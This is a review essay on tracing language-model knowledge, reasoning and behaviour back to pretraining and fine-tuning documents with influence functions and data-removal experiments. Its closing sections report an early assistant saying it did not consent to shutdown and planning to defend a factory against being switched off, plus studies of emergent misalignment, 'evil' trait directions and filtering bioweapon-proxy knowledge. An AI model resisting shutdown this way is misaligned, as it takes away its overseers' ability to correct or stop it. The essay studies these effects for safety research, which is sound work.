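The model's wrong answers give some support to the idea that it guesses. Chang and colleagues traced the 1,592 wrong answers and found passages stating the model's answer for 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were also correct, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais's occupation, where the dataset expected "comedian". But far more of the retrieved passages matched only part of the query or answer, as they would if the model had guessed from partial information.

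TrackStar found supporting passages more often as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training went on. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. But this could simply be because larger models know more of the facts, since tracing a small model's guess can only lead to associations.

Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence for 40 factual questions per model. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the 7-billion-parameter model's questions and 30% of the 35-billion-parameter model's. They expected the lower figure because the larger model's questions were more obscure, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened. Only 16 of the 40 questions were the same for both models, so the two figures can't establish a trend with model size.

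Both figures are far above chance. If 100 of the 5 million documents stated an answer, a random 500 would include at least one about 1% of the time. So documents that state a fact do tend to rank highly. The answers often appeared in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese, where an English word search could miss them.

The questions for which the answer didn't appear are harder to interpret. The sample may not have contained a document with the answer. Ruis and colleagues also chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and they traced the model's own completion. When that completion was wrong, there is no particular reason to expect a document with the correct answer to support it.

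### Filtering facts out of the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues filtered facts out of the training data and then tested, in the same models, whether influence scores pointed to the removed sentences. They trained one model on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The questions came from BEAR, a multiple-choice benchmark with an average of 32 answers per question. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. They kept only facts with at least ten co-occurrences in the corpus, to exclude those the model had little chance to learn.

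The filtered versions leave out every sentence that names both entities, including under other names. They also leave out sentences that name only one of the entities if it has fewer than 30,000 mentions. Sentences that name only a more common entity, such as France, stay in because removing them would have changed the corpus too much.

| Corpus | Facts tested | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Facts learned only by the full model | Best share of top-ten sentences naming both entities |
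|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 35% |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 26% |

Filtering reduced accuracy by less than four points, but this understates how much the models' answers changed. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of those (about 40%) wrong. The net drop was small because the filtered model also got roughly 160 facts right that the full model had missed.

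Sindlinger and colleagues think some of the gains occurred because fewer wrong answers competed with the right one. For example, if filtering removes "Warsaw", the model is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Other gains and losses are probably random, because the two models were each trained only once, on data in different orders. So the 261 facts probably include some that the filter didn't affect.

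For the facts that only the full model knew, they computed influence on 5 million sentences plus those the filter had removed. Among the top ten sentences K-FAC ranked for the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. That 19% is still far more than chance would produce. If 50 sentences in 5 million named both entities, a random ten would include one of them about once in 10,000 draws.

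Single mentions are much more common than co-occurrences, so more of them can rank highly. Some also rank highly because of the scoring method. In the same top ten, 22% of the sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these named a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranking to unit normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. The method is probably at fault here, since a model can learn almost nothing from a dateline about which country Buenos Aires is in.

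### Removing documents while the model is learning

Nadkarni and colleagues changed the data only during the part of training when a model learned a fact. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models early in pretraining, when the models learned most of the facts tested. A fact counted as learned only if the model kept answering correctly for some time after first getting it right. They replaced some documents with unrelated ones, usually of the same length, and reran 150 or 500 training steps. They repeated each condition five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

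Replacing the documents that named both entities changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the data and lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. Replacing every document that named either entity stopped the models learning the facts, but it changed 17% to 44% of the data. In both cases, accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Moving co-occurrences to an earlier part of training made the models learn some, but not all, of the facts sooner.

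These results suggest that documents naming only one entity matter. But Nadkarni and colleagues matched exact strings, so a document that mentions "the French capital, Paris" without using the word "France" would not count as a co-occurrence. Although it states the fact, it would be deleted only in the larger removal. The larger removal therefore can't show whether the models learned from loosely related text or from statements that the first search missed. The models may also have learned part of the fact before the repeated steps.

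In a second experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science, which often can't be reduced to two names. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents that BM25 ranked highest. Accuracy fell by 12.7 to 41.5 points, depending on the model and the set of questions. Replacing the same number of documents chosen by an embedding method lowered accuracy by 3.8 to 30.4 points. They also had GPT-5 judge samples of the matched documents from both experiments. It rated between 9.8% and 61.3% of them as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and method.

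The documents BM25 found mattered a great deal while the models were learning, but the passages it found for Chang and colleagues had relatively little effect on a finished model. The two studies used different models and questions, but we would expect this result if a document's gradient shrinks once the model has learned the document's content. Nadkarni and colleagues did not test documents chosen by an influence method, so their results don't show whether such a method would have done better.

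In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replacing names with labels such as "PERSON184" throughout the pretraining corpus sharply reduced factual accuracy. Without being given a source text, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text correctly answered 33.8% of the factual questions in LAMA, compared with 3.7% for the matching model trained on anonymised text.

This is weak evidence about which documents teach a fact, because the researchers anonymised the test questions as well. A model can't give a person's birthplace if a label replaces the person's name in the question, whatever the model learned in pretraining. Anonymising the corpus also removed both the statements of facts and the single mentions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

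### Telling the explanations apart

There is good evidence that influence methods miss some of the documents that teach facts. In Yu and colleagues' test with invented facts, the standard gradient methods missed most of the known sources when 50 documents stated the same fact. The podcast and the dateline are also signs of error.

The evidence that models learn facts from text that never states them is weaker, because filters miss some of the statements. But the model trained on filtered Wikipedia still answered 17.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 0.04% for random guessing, and the missed statements seem unlikely to explain all of those answers. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and colleagues (2025), who also found correct answers about facts with no matched co-occurrence and attributed them to a preference for common answers and to transfer from related facts.

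Both explanations are probably right, but for different kinds of facts. Some facts are easy to guess. For example, a model that has learned that many people called Alemayehu are Ethiopian can often give the right city without having read about the person. An obscure date, such as the opening year of a library, is much harder to guess, and the model probably needs a document that states it. Current benchmarks mix the two kinds of facts, and a correct answer doesn't show whether the model guessed or learned the fact from a document.

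Researchers could test whether the model is answering by association or the gradient methods are wrong by using facts for which the obvious guess is incorrect. The Victoria Park in Chang and colleagues' dataset is in Australia, but their model answered "United Kingdom", which also has a Victoria Park. A model that gets such a question right is unlikely to have done so by association. If gradient methods still rank passages that name only one entity above those that state the fact when the model answers correctly, the methods are probably wrong.

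Another test would be to take a fact that OLMo 2 learned between two known checkpoints and compute influence at the earlier one, before the gradients of the documents stating the fact had shrunk. If those documents rank much higher there than at the end of training, the final model's scores understate their influence. This test requires no retraining, but it can't show that the documents taught the fact.

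Only retraining can show that. Researchers could start with facts that a model learned from the full corpus and train new models without different sets of sentences:

| Sentences removed | Expected result if influence scores miss the cause | Expected result if the model also learns from other text |
|---|---|---|
| Those that state the fact | The model loses the fact | The model often keeps the fact |
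| Highly ranked ones that don't state it | No more loss than in the control | More loss than in the control |
| Control: random ones that name the same entity | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |

A fourth model, trained without either of the first two sets, would show whether each set can make up for the loss of the other. Each condition would need several training runs to average out random differences.

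Sindlinger and colleagues' setup would be practical for this. Removing 1,000 highly ranked sentences for each of the 261 facts, at about 25 tokens per sentence, would cut less than 0.2% of the Wikipedia corpus. They estimate that reproducing all their reported experiments, including those on grammar, would take about 730 hours on a single graphics processor.

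## Do reasoning answers come from particular documents or from many?

A model needs a source to give the year a library opened, but it can work out that (7 − 4) × 7 is 21 even if no document in its corpus contains that calculation. It may have memorised 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21 and combined them, or it may have learned to subtract and multiply from many documents with other numbers.

Earlier evidence fits both explanations. Several studies cited by Ruis and colleagues, including one by Razeghi and colleagues (2022), found that models reason better about problems that resemble common ones in their training data. When a type of problem is common, a model has more answers to memorise, but also more practice at solving such problems. In 2024, Razeghi, Ivison and colleagues traced mathematical reasoning back to pretraining data, and Antoniades, Wang and colleagues used pretraining data to study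 the wider question of whether language models' abilities come from generalisation or memorisation.

### Eighty questions and five million documents

Ruis and colleagues compared two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions came from tasks that the model got right at least 80% of the time in a trial. Both models answered the same 20 questions about the slope of a line between two points. For the other 20 reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic and the larger one solved linear equations.

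The study sampled 5 million sequences of 512 tokens, about 2.5 billion tokens, including several from every batch of the pretraining run. It estimated the curvature with EK-FAC on 100,000 documents and computed each document's influence on the whole answer, including the written steps. It could not go much beyond 80 questions per model because all the query gradients had to fit in memory.

To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the answer's information content, which is its total loss over all tokens, in nats. A document with an influence of 0.5 on a 10-nat answer has a score of 0.05 per nat.

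The main result is that documents with a high score for one slope question also tended to have high scores for the others. The same was true of questions within the other reasoning tasks, although the effect was strong in only three of the four combinations of model and task. The correlation was strongest for the larger model's slope questions. Scores were unrelated for most pairs of factual questions and most pairs of questions from different reasoning tasks.

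Ruis and colleagues also searched the top-ranked documents for answers and for worked methods:

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 2 | 0 |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total appearances of such methods in the top 100 | 38 | 51 |
| Different documents behind those appearances | 18 | 8 |

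The search favoured the memorisation explanation, since it counted an answer as found even if its steps were in separate documents. Answers to factual questions had appeared in the top 500 much more often than answers to reasoning questions. The documents that gave methods included a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line and a multiple-choice exam question about the slope formula. For the larger model, the same eight documents kept recurring across the 20 questions. But on average, only two or three of the top 100 documents gave methods. Many other highly ranked documents contained similar step-by-step calculations with different numbers.

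Code was common among the influential documents for reasoning. The question-and-answer site StackExchange supplied about ten times as many influential documents as its share of the corpus would predict, and other code sources supplied about twice as many. Code was also common among the documents with the most negative influence, so these results don't show that adding code to a corpus would improve reasoning.

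### Less influence per document, but not more evenly spread

Individual documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and their influence varied less between questions. Both differences were larger in the 35-billion-parameter model, even on the questions the two models shared. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a more general set of documents for reasoning.

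Each document can have less influence on a reasoning answer even when the top documents hold a larger share of the total. Suppose the positive scores for a factual answer add up to 20, of which the top documents contribute 5, and those for a reasoning answer add up to 3, of which the top documents contribute 1. The top documents then account for a quarter of the total for the factual answer and a third for the reasoning answer. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern in the larger model, where the top documents held a slightly larger share of the influence for reasoning than for factual answers. The difference may be noise, because the top document for the most concentrated question had nothing to do with the question. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model might need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence on factual answers over more documents.

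### From correlated scores to a learned procedure

Ruis and colleagues take the correlations as a sign that the models learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them. They report p-values below 4 × 10⁻⁸, but with 5 million documents, a correlation of only about 0.0025 would give a p-value that low. The p-values therefore rule out chance but don't show that the relationship is strong.

Influence scores for two queries may also correlate because, under the influence formula, any document gets similar scores for queries with similar gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters, with equal curvature in both directions, and document gradients scatter evenly around zero. If two slope questions have gradients (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), their scores have a correlation of 0.92 across the documents, whatever the documents contain. The correlation would probably be the same across similar documents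 that the model had never trained on.

The shared first parameter could hold the slope formula, the tendency to write answers in numbered steps, or both. Ruis and colleagues tested this with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. They acknowledge that the formatting of the steps explains some of the correlation in the original questions, but the controls make shared wording unlikely to explain all of it. The remaining correlation is good evidence that the finished model uses much the same parameters for every slope question, which would be surprising if it had memorised each answer separately. It doesn't show which documents shaped those parameters.

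The absence of answers from the top-ranked documents is more direct evidence against memorisation, at least for arithmetic. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample and found documents that contained an intermediate result but ranked outside the top 500. For the slope and equation questions they found only three such results, so the answers may not have appeared among the top documents because they weren't in the sample.

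Even for arithmetic, the low scores could come from gradients that shrank during training. The models were good at these sums, so a page stating that 7 − 4 = 3 would have little influence on the finished model even if such pages had taught it the answer. The models got many of the factual questions wrong, so the supporting documents for those questions may have kept larger gradients.

Ruis and colleagues also consider whether reasoning depends on documents so rare that their sample missed them. They think this unlikely because the influential documents they did find were clearly relevant, and because models would hardly need rare documents to learn to subtract and multiply small numbers. I find this convincing for such simple tasks, but the argument would be weaker for specialised mathematics.

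The researchers tested whether influence scores predict accuracy by removing highly influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents or those with the most similar gradients. They did not repeat this test on pretraining data.

### How copying skills form in small models

Like Grosse and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues left out the attention layers, where some kinds of reasoning take place. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied attention directly and tested their findings by changing the pretraining data.

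An attention layer contains several attention heads, which pass information between tokens in different ways. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If the text contains "Addis Ababa" and later "Addis", the head raises the probability of "Ababa". It does this for any repeated pair, including pairs absent from the training data. Researchers think such heads help with in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the rest.

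Chen and colleagues replaced the query in the influence formula with a measure of how well a chosen head does its job, and used only that head's parameters. They worked with four Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters and scored all the data from the part of training in which the heads formed. They then repeated that part of training, either cancelling the gradients of the highest-scoring samples or training on extra copies of them. In both cases they changed no more than 10% of the samples.

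Removing the influential samples made the induction heads form later or more weakly, and adding extra copies made them form sooner. Making the same changes to random samples had almost no effect. The method also worked for previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one.

Many of the influential samples were repetitive text such as XML, LaTeX, code and database records. One was a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". Samples chosen for one induction head also affected other induction heads in the same model, but had much less effect on other kinds of heads.

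No particular sample was essential, since the models eventually reached similar induction scores whether the influential samples were removed or repeated. The evidence shows only that these samples affect when the heads form, although Chen and colleagues call them necessary. In the smallest model, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, yet the heads still developed when the researchers cancelled the gradients of a random 95% of samples. Influential samples from much earlier or later in training also worked about as well as those from the critical period. Chen and colleagues conclude that evidence for the skill accumulates steadily throughout training, even though the skill appears suddenly.

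In-context learning, measured as the difference between the model's loss on the 500th token of a text and its average loss on the first 50, improved or worsened along with the induction heads. The researchers describe this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but accept that something else could explain the link. Repetitive text might improve both separately, since the experiment changed the data and not the heads themselves.

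The researchers also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not have the resources to retrain them. The causal result therefore covers a simple copying skill in small models, not mathematical reasoning.

### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

If many similar documents teach a skill, it may make more sense to score groups of documents. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They used an existing classification of web pages into 24 topics, such as literature or health, and 24 formats, such as news articles or customer support, which combine to give 576 groups.

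The largest group has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, and the top ten contain 28% of the tokens. To measure small groups as well as large ones, Matlin and colleagues took up to 10,000 documents from each, for a total of 5.68 million from a corpus of 1.26 billion. They scored the documents with TrackStar, averaged the scores within each group, and standardised the averages so that 0 is the mean over all groups and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

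They traced performance on four multiple-choice tests instead of individual answers:

- SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations
- ARC-Challenge, which tests reasoning about science
- the social science questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
- the science, technology and mathematics (STEM) questions from MMLU

SocialIQA's group scores correlated only weakly with those of the other three tests, at 0.06, 0.09 and 0.22. The other three correlated more strongly with each other. The paper gives the range of those correlations as 0.53 to 0.86 in one place and 0.76 to 0.86 in another, but only the first is consistent with its own summary statistic. The most helpful format for those three tests was documentation, such as manuals and technical references, while for SocialIQA it was customer support.

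Much of the difference between SocialIQA and the other tests comes from one group, customer support pages about literature, which are mostly short question-and-answer texts from book clubs. Their average score was +16.0 for SocialIQA, −1.9 for ARC-Challenge, −5.8 for MMLU STEM and −7.3 for MMLU social sciences. The group accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's scores. Leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests to between 0.35 and 0.37, still lower than the correlations among those tests. The group also accounts for most of the apparent importance of customer support and literature in general. Without it, customer support would have about the same average score as documentation for SocialIQA.

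The method may also partly explain the group's extreme scores in both directions. The group's documents average 245 words, and Sindlinger and colleagues found that scaling every gradient to the same length can give short texts too much weight. If the documents resemble one another, their gradients would also point in similar directions and would not cancel out when averaged.

Matlin and colleagues also scored tests of social bias, negotiation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think or want), which did not show the same pattern. The groups that supported these tests most consistently were documentation, legal notices and academic writing, and several of these groups also supported the science tests. The unusual profile may therefore be specific to SocialIQA rather than true of social reasoning in general.

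### Testing the groups with unlearning

Matlin and colleagues then used unlearning, which can also damage related knowledge, to test the scores. For each topic, they unlearned the documents with the highest influence on a test and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from unlearning random documents on the same topic. They did this with three random seeds for each of the 24 topics. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's public data page, gives the sizes of the two sets as 200 influential documents and 1,000 random ones. Matlin and colleagues report these median differences on their project page:

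| Test | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning influential documents (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The result is strong for SocialIQA, where unlearning the influential documents did more damage than unlearning five times as many random ones. It is weak for MMLU STEM, and there is no clear effect for MMLU social sciences. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones.

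These comparisons hold the topic fixed, so they test whether the scores can pick out important documents within a topic, not whether groups with high average scores matter more than other groups. A separate experiment with ToMBench, a theory-of-mind test, compared topics directly and found essentially no correlation between a topic's influence score and how much unlearning it lowered accuracy. Unlearning documents about social life, which had only a middling score, lowered accuracy on three kinds of social question by about 24 percentage points after correcting for a control, while unlearning science documents had almost no effect.

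The revised version of the paper, from August 2026, changes little for Olmo 3. The data page gives the highest correlation between SocialIQA and another test as 0.21, not 0.22, and the unlearning result for SocialIQA is still 1.6 points. The revision mainly adds a repeat of the experiment on two other open models. Influence-guided unlearning again caused selective damage, but different parts of the corpus supported each skill.

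### Documents or groups

Attributing skills to groups of documents has clear advantages over attributing them to single documents. Matlin and colleagues consider the scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret. If the errors are independent, averaging over 10,000 documents makes the error in the average 100 times smaller than the error in a single score. Group scores also suit the decisions of developers, who usually adjust how much of each kind of text goes into a corpus. And changing a whole group is more likely to have an effect large enough to measure by retraining.

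But an average score per document doesn't measure how much a group contributed to the model. The book-club group has about 34,000 documents in the full corpus, while the group for creative writing about literature has 10.7 million. If the groups' effects simply added up, the larger one would need only about a three-hundredth of the average influence to contribute as much. The average is useful for deciding what text to add, but explaining where a skill came from also requires the group's size. Even multiplying the two gives an unreliable total, because some documents are redundant.

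The choice of groups also affects which patterns are visible. The documents that Ruis and colleagues found for slope questions included code and an exam question, which a classification by topic and format would probably put in different groups. The samples that helped induction heads form shared repetition but had even less in common on the surface. Averaging over groups like "software documentation" could hide both patterns, since most documents in such a group would neither be relevant to slope questions nor contain that kind of repetition.

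Researchers can also use the scores of individual documents to define the group. Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 most influential samples for induction heads in their smallest model and had a language model describe the patterns in them, then write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this text during the critical period raised the induction score at the end of that period by 10% to 16% in all four Pythia models, although none of the added text came from the original corpus.

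For the smallest model, the generated text worked better than the influential natural samples when the researchers added 50,000 samples or fewer, but worse when they added 100,000. Chen and colleagues think the generated text had become too repetitive, because the programs could produce only a limited number of patterns.

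## Which documents shape unsafe and misaligned behaviour?

If a few recognisable kinds of text cause an unsafe behaviour, a developer can leave them out of the next corpus. But filtering out the obvious examples will leave most of the cause in place if the behaviour comes from weak signals throughout the corpus.

### An assistant that objected to being shut down

Grosse and colleagues traced several answers in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant talked like an AI with goals of its own. They compared the most influential training sequences for a model with 810 million parameters and one with 52 billion. The table gives examples.

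| What the assistant wrote | Influential text, smaller model | Influential text, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| It did not consent to being shut down, because it enjoyed living and learning | A history of Anglican bishops in America; an article about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing" | A novel in which a ship's computer called Hal is sorry that its crew cannot stay; a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert |
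| A plan for making paperclips that included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down | The word "paper" repeated over and over | An article on how an AI might hide its abilities until it could protect itself |
| Its goals were to become superintelligent, acquire resources and survive | A page about Minecraft servers, where players gather resources and defend themselves | An essay arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would want to disable its own off switch |

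The smaller model's sequences mostly just shared words with the answers. For the larger model, the top sequences for the shutdown answer were largely science fiction about lifelike AIs, many of which want to preserve themselves. The top sequences for the other two answers were almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. Many discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that causes disaster by pursuing a harmless goal too far.

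Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating stories and descriptions of AI. If it had planned its answers, they would have expected to see influential sequences about complex plans, but they saw none. They also saw no near-copies of the answers, which suggests the assistant wasn't reciting them, because when they traced six famous passages that it could recite, the exact passage always appeared among the top sequences. But they call the evidence against planning weak, since a model could learn to plan from a great many examples, none of which would rank highly.

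The rankings are limited because the researchers searched only part of the pretraining data and used pretrained models to trace a tuned assistant. The rankings also don't show that a model trained without the Hal novel would have agreed to be shut down. That seems doubtful, because the researchers found that influence on typical answers was spread over many sequences, with no single one dominating.

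The ranking also depends on which of the model's layers are used in the calculation. For the answer about becoming superintelligent, Grosse and colleagues rescored the 10,000 most influential sequences using a third of the layers at a time. The essay about the coffee robot ranked first for the middle layers, while a business text about organisations that "survive and thrive" ranked first for the upper layers. That phrase also appears in the assistant's answer.

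### Whole documents or selected tokens

Toxic language, such as insults and threats, is easier to study than self-preservation because a classifier can score it automatically. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text. They collected prompts with toxic completions from a public benchmark and averaged the gradients of those completions. They scored every training document with EK-FAC influence functions, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained from scratch.

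Removing documents worked badly as a way to reduce toxicity. Removing up to 10% of them lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

Coalson and colleagues blame the scores. Documents with high influence often contained common words and punctuation that had nothing to do with toxicity. A single score per document can also miss a short toxic passage or condemn the harmless text around it. They made four changes:

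- They subtracted each document's influence on non-toxic completions.
- They scored every token separately.
- They selected high-scoring tokens, along with their immediate neighbours, from documents where such tokens were common. The selection stopped at 2% of all tokens.
- They trained the model to avoid the selected tokens instead of deleting them.

The new training loss is

loss = −Σ log p (ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p (selected tokens)

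where p is the probability the model gives to a token and λ is 1. The first sum is the usual loss. A selected token with p = 0.5 contributes −0.69, and training lowers the loss by pushing p towards zero.

To measure the effect, they generated 25 completions for each prompt. The table shows the highest toxicity score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows the share of prompts with at least one completion scoring 0.5 or more. All results are for the 160-million-parameter model.

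| Training | Highest toxicity per prompt | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.557 | 56.0% | 25.84 |
| Documents with banned words replaced | 0.413 | 39.0% | 25.63 |
| Documents a classifier rates as toxic replaced | 0.339 | 30.4% | 25.63 |
| IF-Guide | 0.101 | 5.4% | 26.77 |

Across four models of up to about 1 billion parameters, IF-Guide reduced the first measure by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 and the second by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. Fluency fell more in the larger models. The perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 17.83 to 23.01.

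This comparison does not establish that attribution should score tokens instead of documents, because it also changes the query, the selection rule and the intervention. The penalty may account for much of the result. When Coalson and colleagues used it to fine-tune a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, toxicity also fell sharply, even though that model had learned from a different corpus and the penalised tokens can account for at most part of its toxicity. They also found signs that a model trained with the penalty contains an internal direction that suppresses toxic output, which a model that had never seen toxic text would be unlikely to develop.

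The classifier results make the unit look even less important. Replacing whole documents that the classifier rated as toxic lowered the first measure by 39%, more than removing half the corpus by influence score did. The comparison favours the classifier, because Coalson and colleagues also used it to measure toxicity afterwards. Even so, toxic documents clearly mattered, and the influence ranking missed many of them.

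### Tracing a direction inside the model

Averaging many toxic completions was already a way around the limits of a single query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that single queries favour superficial matches because the gradient of a completion reflects every token in it, relevant or not. In one example, a model encourages violent revenge and also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the paper's method traced it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

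The method changes what the influence function measures. At each layer, a model represents its input as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some directions in this space correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Kowal and colleagues replace the log-probability of a completion with the strength of such a trait,

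f(x) = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the list of activations for a test input x and v is the direction of the trait. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (1, 2), the strength is 2.2. A training example that moves the activations to (2, 2) raises it to 2.8 and therefore has a positive influence on the trait. The rest of the calculation, including the inverse curvature, stays the same.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Kowal and colleagues used four fine-tuning datasets. Half the examples in each were harmless, and the other half contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model,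 and ranked the examples by influence. They then fine-tuned it again without the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples. A language model rated the answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the rating on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on each. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. For the insecure code, the selected examples gave a rating about ten times higher than the full dataset's rating of about 1.

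A much faster method, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter, does not use gradients or curvature. It scores an example by the dot product of v and the activations the example produces. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. Vector Filter measures whether an example resembles the trait, not how training on it would affect the model. It sometimes failed on the mathematics mistakes, which look nothing like "evil" text.

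Vector Filter nevertheless did best on a real dataset, OpenAssistant, which consists of conversations written by volunteers, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to about 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" rating of 0.8.

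These results concern fine-tuning and don't show that the method would find a trait's sources in a pretraining corpus. The "evil" direction existed before the harmful fine-tuning, so its source lies in pretraining or in earlier tuning. A developer could in principle trace the direction itself through the pretraining data, which might avoid the superficial matches that Grosse and colleagues saw with their smaller model.

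### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The strongest evidence from pretraining itself comes from removing text and training again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents that mention terms from dual-use biology, research that could help or harm people. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main pretraining stage and 9.4% from a shorter later stage. They tested the models on a public set of questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons.

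When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within several hundred steps.

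Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back in the filtered models either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. This fits the idea that circuit breaking suppresses knowledge the model still has, while filtering keeps the model from learning it. However, the filtered models could still use the answer when the researchers put a passage containing it in the prompt.

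The experiment shows that the knowledge came from the removed documents, but not which of them mattered, because the researchers deliberately removed too many documents so that they would miss as few relevant ones as possible. They also did no instruction tuning, so the results don't show how well the difference would survive full post-training.

Filtering has worked less well for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data. After safety tuning, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because propensities differ from knowledge. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus. A propensity, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests, doesn't require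 precise information, and a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour before it can learn to avoid it. This hypothesis fits the results, but they didn't test it directly.

Several AI companies had also mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. The companies' accounts therefore add little evidence about which documents shape unsafe behaviour.

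### What models read about AI

The articles and stories that Grosse and colleagues found raise the possibility that writing about dangerous AI could make AI more dangerous. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed in their text about AI.

Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about AI that behaves well reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Removing most of the AI-related text also lowered the score. Post-training shrank the differences between the models but did not eliminate them. Later fine-tuning on harmless data moved the models part of the way back towards their earlier rates of misalignment.

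This result suggests that post-training covers up some tendencies from pretraining instead of replacing them. It also helps justify Grosse and colleagues' decision to study pretrained models, since a tendency from pretraining can still affect a tuned assistant. But it doesn't show that the particular answers they traced came from pretraining.

Like the passages inserted in the *Hubble* experiments, the synthetic documents show only what new text can do to a model. Removing existing text comes closer to attribution because it tests the effect of leaving out a whole group of documents. The result of the removal implies that ordinary writing about AI contributes to the 45%.

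O'Brien and colleagues had much less success with synthetic text. They mixed in documents with false biology to weaken their models' knowledge further, but this didn't suppress it substantially. Fine-tuning the filtered models on such documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the documents were too disconnected to teach a coherent false belief, and that they made the models better at guessing answers to multiple-choice questions.

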